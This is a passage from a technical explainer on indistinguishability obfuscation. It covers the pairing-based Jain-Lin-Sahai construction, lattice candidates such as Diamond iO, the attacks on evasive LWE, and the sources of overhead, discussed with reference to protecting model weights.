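After these reductions, the task is to compress a truth table slightly while hiding everything else about C. Jain, Lin and Sahai made the table easier to compute. Instead of C(x), each entry holds a randomised encoding of C(x), a longer string that anyone can decode to C(x) but that reveals nothing else about C. A garbled circuit is one example. Each bit of a suitable encoding depends on only a constant number of bits from the circuit's description and the encoding's randomness. Functions with this property form the class NC⁰.

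Every entry needs its own random bits, because reusing them can reveal information about C. Storing separate random bits for all the entries would take at least as much space as the table, so the scheme generates them from a shorter seed. The generator must also be in NC⁰. In 2000 Oded Goldreich proposed a way to build one, in which each output bit applies a fixed rule to a few randomly chosen bits of the seed. With five seed bits, the rule could be

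σ₁ XOR σ₂ XOR σ₃ XOR (σ₄ AND σ₅).

A seed of N bits must produce N^(1+τ) output bits, for some constant τ > 0. With τ = 0.2, a million-bit seed gives about 16 million bits.

The encryption scheme now has to encrypt a string X, made up of C and the seed, so that anyone can compute a much longer string G(X), where G is in NC⁰. The ciphertext must be polynomially shorter than G(X), which rules out publishing G(X) itself, even though that would hide everything else about X perfectly.

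### What a pairing can compute

A pairing uses groups in which anyone can compute g^x from x, but recovering x from g^x should be infeasible. Given g^x and g^y, anyone can multiply them to get g^(x+y). The pairing function e also allows one multiplication of the hidden numbers:

e(g^x, g^y) = g_T^(xy).

The result lies in a different group, where nobody can apply the pairing again. Anyone can therefore compute a degree-two polynomial, such as x₁x₂ + x₃, on hidden numbers. If the answer is 0 or 1, they can recognise it by comparing the result with g_T^0 and g_T^1.

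The same comparison would reveal a bit that the owner had encoded directly. FE schemes for degree two therefore first replace the bits with randomised numbers that still give the right answer in the intended quadratic computation. Jain and colleagues credit this technique to earlier work.

The generator's degree is too high for pairings. Pairings work modulo a large prime p, where the XOR of two bits x and y is x + y − 2xy, so each further XOR raises the degree. Goldreich's five-bit rule has degree five. Choosing a simpler generator does not help, because each output bit must depend on at least five seed bits for the generator to stretch its seed enough.

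### From degree five to degree two

Jain, Lin and Sahai split the encrypted string into a public part P and a secret part S. Since P is public, anyone can compute complicated expressions from it without a pairing. So the computation can have any constant degree in P, as long as it has degree two in S. P must reveal nothing about X, and P and S together must still be much shorter than the output.

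They used the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption to do this for the generator's seed σ. Let A be a public random matrix with ℓ rows and N columns, and let s be a secret list of ℓ random numbers modulo p. Let e be a list of N errors, most of which are zero. Each error is a random number with probability 1/ℓ^δ, for some constant δ between 0 and 1. The LPN assumption over large fields is that sA + e looks random to any efficient attacker who has A. The owner can therefore publish

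b = sA + e + σ mod p

without revealing the seed.

Someone who knew s could compute b − sA, which equals σ + e, the correct seed except in the few places where e is not zero. Applying Goldreich's rule to those values gives a polynomial in b and s. Its degree in b does not matter, since b is public, but its degree in the secret s is still five.

To bring that down to two, the owner multiplies the entries of s together in advance. The secret part S contains the product of every group of up to three entries. A term of degree five is then the product of two stored numbers, for example

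s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅ = (s₁s₂s₃)(s₄s₅).

The list of products stays short enough because s is much shorter than the seed. If N is a million, the owner can choose ℓ = 100, which gives about 100³, or a million, products. That is comparable to the seed's length, while the generator's output is polynomially longer.

### Correcting the errors without revealing them

Some of the outputs are now wrong because they depend on seed positions with errors. The owner knows the correct outputs and could publish corrections, but a full list would be as long as the output. A list of only the wrong positions would be short enough, but it would reveal where the errors in e are. An attacker could then discard the affected equations and solve for s with ordinary linear algebra.

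The owner instead divides the list of corrections into blocks and arranges each block as a square matrix whose entries are nearly all zero. A matrix with at most t nonzero entries has rank at most t, so it is the product of a matrix U with t columns and a matrix V with t rows. For instance, a 3 × 3 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 7 in the second row and third column is the product of the column (0, 7, 0) and the row (0, 0, 1).

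A block of 10,000 corrections forms a 100 × 100 matrix. If at most three are nonzero, U and V together contain 600 numbers. The owner includes U and V in S. Multiplying U by V is a degree-two computation, which a pairing can do, and adding the product to the outputs corrects every error. The user performs the same calculation on every block and never learns which outputs were wrong.

The method saves space only when blocks are large. An output is one bit, while a number modulo p takes about 256 bits in typical pairing groups, so 600 numbers take about 15 times as much space as 10,000 output bits. With three errors per block, the method starts to save space at about 2.4 million outputs per block. The theorem only needs the saving to appear once the parameters are large enough, which is a much weaker requirement than practical efficiency.

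The errors must be spread out so that every block has few of them. They almost always are, because Goldreich's generator connects outputs to seed bits at random. If a block has too many, the owner replaces both P and S with zeros. The chance of this is subexponentially small, so the proof still holds.

Security follows in two steps. Under the LPN assumption, nobody can tell if the owner replaces b with random numbers. After that replacement, nothing public depends on the seed, so the generator's output looks random, assuming the generator is secure. The pairing-based encryption protects S. The same method works for the other NC⁰ functions in the construction, including the randomised encoding. The result is the slightly compressed truth table that the recursion turns into iO.

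### Which assumptions each version needs

The first version of Jain and colleagues' paper appeared in August 2020 and relied on four assumptions. The conference version (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) replaced the assumption about pairings. Later that year, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over F_p, DLIN, and PRGs in NC^0* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) removed the LWE assumption and simplified the construction. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) then replaced the assumption about pseudorandom generators.

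| Version | Pairings | Noisy linear equations | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | SXDH | LPN over large fields, LWE | PRG in NC⁰ |
| Conference version, 2021 | DLIN | LPN over large fields, LWE | PRG in NC⁰ |
| Streamlined version, 2021 | DLIN | LPN over large fields | PRG in NC⁰ |
| Ragavan and colleagues, 2024 | DLIN | LPN over large fields, sparse LPN | No separate assumption |

SXDH applies to pairings between two different groups. It assumes that in each group, an attacker who has g^x and g^y cannot distinguish g^(xy) from a random element. The decision linear assumption (DLIN) applies to pairings on a single group. It assumes that an attacker who has g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(yt), where x, y, r and t are random and secret, cannot distinguish g^(r+t) from a random element.

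In sparse LPN, each equation involves only a few of the secret bits, and a small fraction of the answers are flipped. Each equation is a simple local function, so it can replace the generator. Ragavan and colleagues' version therefore depends on only two kinds of problem, pairings and noisy linear equations. It would remain secure against an attack that broke every generator in NC⁰ but neither form of LPN.

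These three assumptions have a much better record than those behind the multilinear maps, and none of them was invented for an iO proof. Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham introduced DLIN in 2004 for short digital signatures, and cryptographers have used it widely since. Researchers have studied generators like Goldreich's for more than twenty years. LPN goes back to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s, and Jain and colleagues report that all known attacks on the version they need take about 2^(ℓ^(1−δ)) steps.

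The general problems are better studied than the exact versions in the theorem. Cryptographers have used LPN with bits since the 1990s, but the version that combines large prime fields with an error rate of 1/ℓ^δ for any small δ first appeared explicitly in 2018, in work on secure computation. The proof also needs all the assumptions to hold with subexponential strength, while many ordinary uses need only standard strength. An attack could therefore invalidate the iO proof without breaking the everyday schemes based on the same problems.

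Pairings are also vulnerable to quantum computers, whatever parameters are chosen. In 1994 Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm that recovers x from g^x. A sufficiently large quantum computer could use it to read the numbers hidden in S and break the obfuscation in polynomial time. Obfuscated models released today would lose their protection once such a computer existed. No comparable quantum attack on LPN or Goldreich's generator is known, but they cannot protect the program once the pairing fails. Jain and colleagues list iO that resists quantum computers as an open problem, and the quantum threat is one of the main reasons researchers are trying to replace the pairing with lattices.

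## Can it be built from lattices alone?

An obfuscator that used only lattices might resist quantum computers, because nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on learning with errors (LWE), the standard lattice problem. NIST, the American standards institute, has standardised encryption based on LWE, as *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024) notes. Lattice schemes also consist largely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. Machina iO, apparently the only project now trying to implement general-purpose iO, uses GPUs.

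Nobody has built iO from LWE alone. Every lattice candidate so far adds a newer assumption, and researchers have broken at least some version of most of these assumptions.

### Learning with errors

LWE starts with a secret list s of n numbers, a public random matrix B with n rows, and a list e of small random errors. All arithmetic is modulo a number q. The LWE assumption is that an efficient algorithm that has B cannot distinguish

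sB + e mod q

from a list of random numbers.

For a toy example, let q = 97 and s = (5, 11). Each column of B gives one equation.

| Column of B | Exact answer | Error | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 3 | 36 | +1 | 37 |
| 7, 41 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 50, 8 | 47 | +2 | 49 |

Treating the first two published answers as exact and solving them with school algebra gives (28, 52), which is far from the secret. With only two unknowns, an attacker could try all 9,409 possible secrets and, given a few more equations, keep the one that nearly fits them all. Real schemes have hundreds or thousands of unknowns, and the best known attacks take far too long to be practical.

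To encrypt a bit, the sender adds about q/2 to an answer if the bit is 1. In the first row, 37 would become 85. The key holder subtracts the exact answer, 36, and gets 1 if the bit is 0 or 49 if it is 1. Rounding to the nearer of 0 and 48 removes the error and recovers the bit.

### Computing on an encoded circuit

Suegami, Enrico Bottazzi and Gayeong Park published Diamond iO in February 2025 and last revised it in June 2026. Diamond iO replaces the recursive encryption in the tree of ciphertexts with matrix products. Suegami explains the construction step by step in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*.

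The owner first encrypts the circuit C with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). So that the user can read the answer after running C on an input x, the owner also supplies the FHE key, hidden in an encoding on which the user can compute. The encoding of a value x is

s(A − xG) + e,

where A is a public random matrix and G is a fixed matrix of powers of two. Adding two encodings adds their values. If c₁ and c₂ encode x₁ and x₂, the user can multiply the values by computing

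c₁G⁻¹(A₂) + x₁c₂ = s(A₁G⁻¹(A₂) − x₁x₂G) + an error.

Here G⁻¹(A₂) is A₂ with its entries written in binary, so multiplying it by G gives A₂ again. The result is an encoding of x₁x₂ under a new public matrix that does not depend on x₁ or x₂. The error stays small if x₁ is 0 or 1.

The user has to know x₁ for this, but not x₂. That is just enough for FHE decryption, which multiplies a ciphertext the user can see by a key the user must not see. After running C under FHE and decrypting on the encodings, the user has

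sA_F + f(x) + e′,

where A_F is the public matrix that results from all these steps and e′ is a small error. The term sA_F is a mask, and subtracting it leaves f(x) with a little noise.

The function f returns (q/2)C(x) + r(x), where r(x) is a pseudorandom number between −q/4 and q/4. Adding r(x) masks e′, which could otherwise leak information about the secrets. The owner encrypts the key for r along with C. If q = 1,000 and the user ends up with 583, then C(x) = 1, because 583 is closer to 500 than to 0.

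### Inserting the input

The encoding must also contain the input x, which the owner does not know in advance. Listing an encoding for every possible input would make the file exponentially long, so the file has to let users build the encoding they need.

If every input had its own matrix A, it would also have its own A_F, and the file would need a separate mask for each. If all inputs shared both A and s, the scheme would be insecure. A user could build encodings for two inputs that differ in one bit and subtract one from the other:

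s(A − 0·G) − s(A − 1·G) = sG, plus a small error.

The matrix A cancels, and the powers of two in G reveal s bit by bit. For example, suppose s is the single number 45 and q = 128. One entry of sG is 64 × 45 mod 128, which is 64. If s were even, this entry would be 0. A small error can't turn 0 into 64, so the last binary digit of s is 1. The entry 32 × 45 mod 128 then gives the next digit, and so on.

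Diamond iO keeps A the same for all inputs but changes the secret. For a circuit with two input bits, the owner picks secret matrices S₀ and S₁ for the first bit and T₀ and T₁ for the second.

| Input | Secret |
|---|---|
| 00 | sS₀T₀ |
| 01 | sS₀T₁ |
| 10 | sS₁T₀ |
| 11 | sS₁T₁ |

Subtracting the encodings for two inputs no longer cancels A, because each encoding multiplies it by a different secret.

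The user still has to get from s to the right product without learning any of these matrices. The owner makes this possible with short preimages. Given a matrix B and a target P, a short preimage is a matrix K with small entries such that BK = P. Finding one is hard in general, but easy for someone who generated B together with a secret trapdoor.

For example, let the modulus be 101, B = (17, 40, 73) and the target 67. The column K = (2, −1, 1) works because 34 − 40 + 73 = 67. If s = 30 and the errors are 1, 0 and −1, then sB + e is (6, 89, 68). Multiplying that by K gives −9, which is 92 modulo 101. Without errors, the result would be 30 × 67, which is 91 modulo 101. The user has turned an encoding of s under B into an encoding of s under 67, with an error of 1, without learning s. If K had large entries, it would have made the errors too large for the result to be useful.

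For the two-bit circuit, the owner picks random matrices B₀, B₁ and B₂ with trapdoors and publishes sB₀ + e and four short preimages:

B₀K₀ = S₀B₁, B₀K₁ = S₁B₁, B₁L₀ = T₀B₂, B₁L₁ = T₁B₂.

On the input 01, the user multiplies by K₀ and then by L₁. Leaving out the small errors, the chain is

sB₀ → sS₀B₁ → sS₀T₁B₂.

The real matrices are larger because they also carry the encrypted circuit and the FHE key. Each step writes its input bit into a position that starts as zero. A circuit with 100 input bits needs 200 of these preimages, while a complete list would need 2^100 encodings.

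Two further preimages complete the construction. The first turns the end of the chain into the encoding of the encrypted circuit, the input and the FHE key, and the second turns it into the mask, which for this input is sS₀T₁A_F. The user computes on the encoding, subtracts the mask and rounds. Because A_F is the same for every input, the owner has to publish only one preimage for the mask.

### What the proof assumes

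LWE alone does not imply that this file is secure, because the file also contains the preimages. In *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) group assumptions like Diamond iO's under the name "LWE with hints". An obfuscator has to reveal its program's outputs, so it must publish extra information that opens them. The assumption is that this information does not reveal the rest of what is hidden.

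Hoeteck Wee and Rotem Tsabary independently proposed evasive LWE in 2022 as a rule for when a short preimage is safe to publish. Let K be a short preimage of P, so that BK = P. Suppose that

sB + e and sP + e′

look random together, where e′ is a fresh random error. Under evasive LWE, sB + e then still looks random to someone who also has K.

The reasoning is that K is useful to an attacker only for multiplying sB + e by it to get sP + eK, where the large term sP should hide the error eK. But eK is not a fresh error. In the example above, the final error of 1 came directly from the original errors and the entries of K. In *Evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues therefore read the assumption as claiming both that preimages are useless except for this multiplication and that an error correlated with other data protects as well as a fresh one.

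The assumption is called evasive because it was meant to avoid the small leftover values that broke multilinear maps. It requires sP + e′ to look random over the whole range from 0 to q − 1, so an obfuscator that relies on it can handle only circuits whose outputs look random. To obfuscate an ordinary circuit, Diamond iO obfuscates C(x) XOR H(x), where H is a hash function. The user computes H(x) separately and cancels it to recover C(x). The proof treats H as a pseudorandom oracle, the same idealisation that Jain and his colleagues used for ideal obfuscation, so the security argument is heuristic when H is a real hash function.

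Diamond iO needs the private-coin version of evasive LWE, in which the attacker does not see the random choices behind P and the accompanying data. The public-coin version, which reveals those choices, is a safer assumption but would not work here because the accompanying data includes an encryption of the secret circuit.

The proof also needs an assumption to establish the first condition, that everything looks random before the preimages are added. The designers introduced all-product LWE for this purpose. With L input bits there are 2^L secrets, each a product of matrices from the same set of 2L. All-product LWE is the assumption that the encodings under all these secrets, each with fresh error, jointly look random.

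Suegami can derive part of this from ordinary LWE. By LWE, S₀B₁ plus a small error looks random, so a proof can replace it with a random matrix and continue along the chain. This argument fails for the encodings that contain A. To hide an input x, a standard proof would take a random matrix A′ and set A = A′ + xG, but a single A cannot have this form for every x. Whether all-product LWE follows from a better-known lattice assumption is an open question.

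Rank attacks are also a risk when secrets are built as products. An attacker arranges the results for many inputs in a table, using the first half of each input to select the row and the second half to select the column. If the results come from matrix products, the table can have a much lower rank than a table of random numbers. Yilei Chen and colleagues published an attack of this type in 2019, and Suegami and co-authors explain in the 2026 revision why it does not apply to all-product LWE.

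### How attackers broke evasive LWE

The broadest private-coin version was in doubt before Diamond iO appeared. In *A Note on Obfuscation-based Attacks on Private-coin Evasive LWE*, Huang, Hung and Yamada (2025) called it quite implausible, because the accompanying data could include an obfuscated program that uses a preimage in a way nobody could match without one. Brzuska, Ünal and Woo (2024) gave simpler counterexamples in *Evasive LWE Assumptions*. For instance, if the first condition hides P, anyone who receives K can compute BK and read P. They also identified three families of the assumption that seemed safe from such counterexamples.

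The attacks of 2025 fall within those families. The simplest one in Agrawal and colleagues' paper works even against a public-coin version. Let p be a number that divides q and every entry of P, and let s be small. If the fresh error e′ is much larger than p, it hides this pattern, so sP + e′ looks random and the first condition holds. But someone with K can compute sP + eK, where eK is smaller than p. If p = 100 and the result is 8,307, the error must be 7. With enough of these exact errors, they can solve linear equations to find e, and then s. The attack requires the fresh error to be larger than eK, and Wee had advised making it smaller.

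A second attack is more serious for obfuscation. One of its targets was the original assumption behind the work of Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada, in *Pseudorandom Multi-Input Functional Encryption and Applications*, who had built iO for functions with random-looking outputs. Two of them were thus attacking their own scheme. After removing the mask, the user of such a scheme has

f(x) + an error from the FHE decryption + other errors.

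f(x) is supposed to hide the errors because it looks random, but the circuit for f can be written in a peculiar way that makes f(x) and the FHE error always both even or both odd. Their sum is then even, so the total is odd only if the other errors add up to an odd number. If f(x) = 41, the FHE error is 3 and the other errors add up to 2, the attacker sees a total of 46 and learns that the other errors have an even sum. Each output gives one such equation about the secret errors. With enough equations, a solution exists if the encodings are genuine but almost certainly not if they are random, so the attacker can tell which they are.

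The same method breaks the assumption behind another obfuscator for pseudorandom functions, which Pedro Branco and colleagues published in 2024. Hsieh and colleagues also found counterexamples to the assumptions of both schemes by examining the leftover errors. They concluded that evasive LWE is still vulnerable to the kind of attack it was designed to avoid.

These attacks show that the assumption is false as originally stated, but they do not recover a program from a sensibly built obfuscator. They need a circuit deliberately written to create the correlation, and the owner of a program has no reason to write one. Suegami proposes repairing Diamond iO either by rounding away the error that the attack uses or by using a fixed, honestly designed circuit for the pseudorandom function. The rounding repair comes from an updated version of Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada's scheme. *Zeroizing attacks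 against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (2025), the published version of the attacks, confirms that this update avoids them.

Agrawal and colleagues go further and propose limits on the assumption. Everyone would have to use one standard form of each circuit, and the fresh error could not be larger than the real one. They conjecture that evasive LWE holds within these limits, but advise waiting until the attacks have stabilised before relying on it. Their caution seems right because the limits are based on the attacks found so far. The second repair also needs a pseudorandom function that is both secure and suited to the encodings. Suegami reported in 2025 that the first one designed for the implementation could not be proven secure.

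Branco and his colleagues had shown that for certain contrived pseudorandom functions, no obfuscator can meet the strong security definition this approach uses. Like the vault and the tester, these functions are self-referential and don't resemble anything an owner would want to obfuscate.

### Hints that leak less

Lattice candidates had been failing for several years before this. *Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO* (Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues, 2020) gave an early construction based on LWE and a new kind of circular security. Circular security assumes that it is safe to publish an encryption of a secret key under that same key. The new version assumed that this stays safe even when some of the encryption's randomness leaks. Hsieh and colleagues list what happened to this assumption and its successors.

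| Assumption | What attackers exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | Published encryption randomness | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Leftover errors | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | Published information about LWE secrets | Direct attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Leftover errors | Counterexample |

A counterexample breaks the assumption for a specific choice of the details it left open, but the direct attack on subspace flooding did not depend on such a choice.

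Every attack used only the hints, or errors that could be computed directly from them. Hsieh and colleagues designed their assumption, circular security with random opening (CRO), to prevent both approaches. It uses an encryption scheme in which an encryption of zero is B̄R, where B̄ is the public key and R is a random matrix with small entries. Publishing R "opens" the ciphertext, because anyone can then compute B̄R and confirm that the ciphertext encrypts zero. If a ciphertext encrypts an answer y, the owner can subtract y and open the result, which reveals y but not the key.

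The equation B̄R = C is exact, whereas with a preimage K the two sides match only approximately, and the difference exposes a combination of secret errors. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the openings in CRO also look random on their own. To break CRO, an attacker would have to combine the openings with the encodings in some new way, because the obvious multiplication produces only a ciphertext that anyone could already compute.

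CRO is also a single, fully specified problem that does not change with the program, whereas evasive LWE is a family of problems, one for each choice of P, which allowed contrived circuits. Using CRO, the owner publishes an encrypted program and a short set of openings. The user computes an encrypted truth table from the program and reads it with the openings. This gives the slightly compressed truth table (XiO) that LWE can turn into full iO.

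*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) took a similar approach. Its hints follow a public random distribution, subject only to the condition that decryption must work. The proof relies on a new assumption, Equivocal LWE, and on NTRU, an older assumption about ratios of small polynomials. NTRU uses lattices with extra algebraic structure, and Anthropic said its November 2026 results had lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this kind.

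Neither proposal has an implementation like Machina iO's. Suegami asks whether CRO could replace evasive LWE in Diamond iO without losing the simple chain of matrices, and nobody seems to have answered the question yet.

### Reducing the problem to pseudorandom functions

In December 2025, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan took a different approach in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*. They proved that a suitable obfuscator for pseudorandom functions alone, combined with LWE, is enough to build iO for every circuit, provided both have subexponential security. If both also resist quantum computers, so does the resulting iO.

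Earlier lattice constructions evaluate an encrypted program under FHE and then publish something that decrypts the output. Branco and colleagues instead use a two-party computation that gives each party one additive share of the output. Each share looks random on its own, so this approach suits obfuscators such as Diamond iO, which can directly handle only functions with random-looking outputs.

Diamond iO currently extends obfuscation from pseudorandom functions to general circuits by idealising a hash function. The new reduction needs no idealisation, so it could in principle replace that step. But it requires a form of security that Branco and colleagues call average-case iO, and someone would have to prove that a lattice obfuscator provides it.

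They also proved that LWE alone gives XiO for general circuits in the pseudorandom oracle model, without evasive LWE or any other assumption about hints. However, the idealisation has to hold for one specific pseudorandom function. The proof also does not yet establish security against quantum attackers, which is the main benefit of using lattices.

### How much confidence the candidates have earned

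LWE deserves a good deal of confidence, but a lattice obfuscator is only as secure as the weakest assumption in its proof. CRO, Equivocal LWE and all-product LWE all date from 2025, and most of the published evidence for them comes from their own designers, who checked them against known attacks. No published attack seems to have broken any of them, or the repaired forms of evasive LWE, by late 2026, but that is a short time. Evasive LWE lasted about three years before the attacks of 2025, and in that time other cryptographers built many schemes on it.

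The pairing-based construction is more trustworthy against ordinary computers. Its assumptions are older, and the only attack certain to break it requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. A lattice obfuscator might resist quantum computers, but an ordinary computer might also break it as soon as next year. For a model owner who had to rely on a proof today, the pairing-based version would be the safer choice, unless the weights had to stay secret for decades.

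## Where does the cost come from?

Every iO scheme described so far is efficient in the formal sense that its file sizes and running times grow only polynomially, but the polynomials are enormous. The overhead comes from nesting encryption inside encryption, security proofs that go through every possible input, writing programs as circuits and, in lattice schemes, accumulated noise. Most of this overhead seems to be a product of present methods, and the only part that anyone has proved unavoidable is small.

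### Encryption inside encryption

In the tree of ciphertexts, each decryption has to run the encryption algorithm for the next level. Suppose that encrypting a message for a function with n gates takes n^k gates. The function one level up contains that encryption algorithm, so encrypting for it takes (n^k)^k, or n^(k²), gates. After L levels, one for each input bit, the cost is

n^(k^L).

With n = 100 and k = 2, three input bits bring this to 10^16 gates, and ten bring it to 10^2048.

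Compactness prevents this rapid growth because each level takes about as much computation as the one below. Without compactness, the method that Ananth and Jain propose in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Compact Functional Encryption* works only for a small, fixed number of inputs.

Overheads still multiply within a level. Suppose, for illustration, that encryption takes λ³ gates and that evaluating each gate inside a functional decryption takes λ³ steps. One decryption then takes λ⁶ steps, which is about 4.4 trillion when λ = 128, and the user needs at least one decryption for every input bit.

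A scheme that is only slightly compact costs far more. In the tree built from compressed truth tables, if a node whose child has size T has size c × T^(1−ε), the sizes level off at

T = c^(1/ε).

If c = 100, the limit is 10,000 for ε = 1/2 but 10^20 for ε = 0.1. Both limits are polynomial in c, so the difference does not affect the theorem.

Nothing suggests that obfuscation requires this nesting. Sora and Enrico called the recursive encryption their largest bottleneck when they planned an implementation, and Diamond iO has since replaced it with matrix products. The remaining overhead comes from the underlying functional encryption, and Suegami still describes its decryption step as dominant.

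### A proof step for every input

Most security proofs for iO turn one program into an equivalent one by switching its answers one input at a time. Switching them all at once would take fewer steps, but the file used in the proof would have to contain every answer. The owner would then have to pad the real file to the same length, so a program with 100 input bits would need room for 2^100 answers. Ananth and Jain's proof therefore handles one combination of inputs at a time, which needs little extra room but takes about 2^L steps for L input bits.

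Each step could give an attacker a small advantage. To keep the total below 2^(−128), the advantage at each step has to be below 2^(−(L+128)). If the best attack on a component with security parameter λ has an advantage of 2^(−λ^γ), the owner needs

λ ≥ (L + 128)^(1/γ).

The table gives the result for three input lengths. The longest, 6,272 bits, is the size of one 28-by-28 greyscale image with eight bits per pixel, about the smallest picture in which a person can read a handwritten digit. The last column compares the cost with what it would be under a proof that loses no security, assuming that cost grows as λ³.

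| Input bits | λ if γ = 1 | λ if γ = 1/2 | Increase in cost if γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 132 | 17,424 | 1.2 times |
| 64 | 192 | 36,864 | 11 times |
| 6,272 | 6,400 | 40,960,000 | 16 billion times |

Some proofs lose more than this. The proof for the tree of compressed truth tables loses a factor of 2^(L(L+1)/2), so for the image the exponent is about 19.7 million instead of 6,272.

There is an informal argument that a general proof cannot avoid the loss. Shi, Ma and Dai call this the input-length barrier in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*. A reduction uses any attacker who can distinguish iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) to solve some hard problem. Suppose C₀ and C₁ differ on one input, and an attacker knows which one. The attacker can tell the obfuscated programs apart by running them on that input. If the reduction worked with this attacker,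 it would solve the hard problem even though nobody had broken iO. So the reduction must somehow depend on the two programs being equivalent, and in general the only known way to establish that is to try all 2^L inputs.

Shi and colleagues say that this is not a formal proof, and list proving or refuting the barrier as an open question. Ananth and Jain similarly said that the subexponential assumptions the loss makes necessary seemed inherent, but that they knew of no proof.

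Implementers mostly ignore the loss. Sora and Enrico planned to set it aside until they built something for production, arguing that using smaller parameters than the proof requires does not immediately lead to an attack. That is sensible for a prototype, and no published attack seems to exploit the gap. Whether the proof still guarantees anything depends on the size of the gap. If each step gives an attacker an advantage of at most 2^(−128), the proof limits the total advantage to 2^(−64) for a 64-bit input. For the image, the limit is 2^6144. Since no probability exceeds 1, that limit guarantees nothing, and the owner can trust the design only because nobody has broken it yet.

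### Programs with a short proof of equivalence

In 2022 Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin avoided the barrier for some programs. Their method requires a proof that the two programs are equivalent, written in PV, a formal system that Stephen Cook devised for reasoning about efficient algorithms. They could then build the security argument from the steps of that proof instead of checking every input.

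It does so by passing through a chain of circuits, each differing from the last in only a small group of gates. If the group has ten input wires, there are 1,024 cases to check, however many inputs the complete circuit has. A chain of a million such changes involves about a billion cases, or 2^30, which raises the exponent from 128 to 158. If the chains were equally long, the exponent would be the same for the image as for a four-bit input.

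Shi and colleagues also used this idea to reduce the running time. In their scheme, both obfuscating and running a program take time nearly proportional to the size of the circuit plus the length of the equivalence proof. They assume FHE, one-way functions and an obfuscator for very small circuits. The estimate leaves out factors that depend on λ, and the small obfuscator has to run for every gate, so the scheme can still be slow.

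Until recently, schemes of this kind for programs with unlimited input length still needed a circuit obfuscator with subexponential security. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Its proof reprograms an obfuscated function on all its inputs at once. The main tool is function secret sharing, which splits a function into two parts that each hide the function but whose outputs add up to the function's output.

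Whether this helps a model's owner depends on how the owner builds the lock. The single-token lock checks whether PRG(p) = y, and its security proof replaces y with a random string that has no matching token. Shi and colleagues use this kind of check as an example of a case that lacks a short proof of equivalence, because no one knows a quick way to show that a string lies outside the generator's range.

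They also describe a check that does have a short proof. The owner publishes a ciphertext Y, and the program tests whether encrypting 0 with the user's random bits produces Y. In the real file, Y encrypts 0, and the random bits used to make it are the token. The security proof replaces Y with an encryption of 1, which nobody can detect without the decryption key. No random bits can then pass the test, because a ciphertext cannot decrypt to both 0 and 1. If the encryption scheme's correctness has a short proof, the owner could lock a model this way without needing a larger λ for longer inputs.

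Requiring a separate permission for every input is harder, because the proof for that scheme went through all the inputs too, in addition to whatever the obfuscator's own proof did. Dujmovic and colleagues removed this kind of loss from two applications, one in fully homomorphic encryption and one in succinct proofs, but licensing a model is a different problem. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some equivalent programs can't be proved equivalent in PV. The 2^L loss is therefore an artefact of the proof method for many useful programs, but it may be unavoidable for programs in general.

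### What circuits waste

An obfuscator that works on Boolean circuits adds overhead for every gate, and even simple arithmetic takes many gates. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, give an example circuit that adds two single bits with six AND, OR and NOT gates. Each further position also has to add a carry, so it needs two copies of that circuit and an OR gate. Adding two eight-bit numbers this way takes 97 gates, while a processor does it in one instruction.

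Circuits also cannot skip work. To choose between two results a and b according to a bit c, a circuit computes both and then outputs

(c AND a) OR ((NOT c) AND b).

Some language models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. If a model uses 2 of 64, a circuit still has to compute all 64, which is 32 times the work in that part of the model. A circuit that can write up to 1,000 tokens also contains 1,000 copies of the network, so a one-word answer takes as long as the longest one. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation for Turing Machines with Unbounded Memory* points out that a circuit's size is proportional to the running time of the computation, even when the program has a much shorter description.

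A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed list of rules and a memory that it can read and rewrite. It can loop, so a short program can run for a long time. By 2015 several groups had shown how to obfuscate Turing machines using an obfuscator for circuits. In the usual design, the owner of a machine M obfuscates a circuit that takes an input x and produces a randomised encoding of the computation M(x). The long computation happens when the user decodes this encoding. The time needed to make the encoding depends on the lengths of M and x, but not on how long M runs.

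The file no longer grows with the running time, and Ananth, Jain and Sahai note that the user's work depends on the actual input instead of the worst case. But the user can see how long each input takes, so the guarantee covers two machines only if they also have the same running time.

For a model that writes text, this would replace the 1,000 copies of the network with one copy and a loop. It would help much less with a single pass through an ordinary network, which does nearly the same multiplications on every input. The weights also make up most of such a program's description, so short code does not make the file small.

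The length limit on inputs remains, and the file grows with that limit. If inputs could be of any length, the owner could obfuscate one universal machine of fixed size and supply the actual program as an encrypted input, as Ananth and colleagues observe. It would then no longer matter how much a large program grows under obfuscation. Nobody has achieved this for all programs under standard assumptions, because of the input-length barrier. The waste from unused branches and maximum lengths comes from using circuits, but today's Turing machine obfuscators still contain a circuit obfuscator that needs a lot of computation.

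### Noise in lattice schemes

Every LWE encoding contains a small error, and computing on encodings makes the errors larger. In Diamond iO, multiplying the values in two encodings with errors e₁ and e₂ gives a new error of

e₁G⁻¹(A₂) + x₁e₂.

The matrix G⁻¹(A₂) contains only zeros and ones, and x₁ is 0 or 1. If the matrix has m rows and no entry of e₁ or e₂ is larger than E, the new error is at most (m + 1)E. After d multiplications in a row, it can reach

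(m + 1)^d × E.

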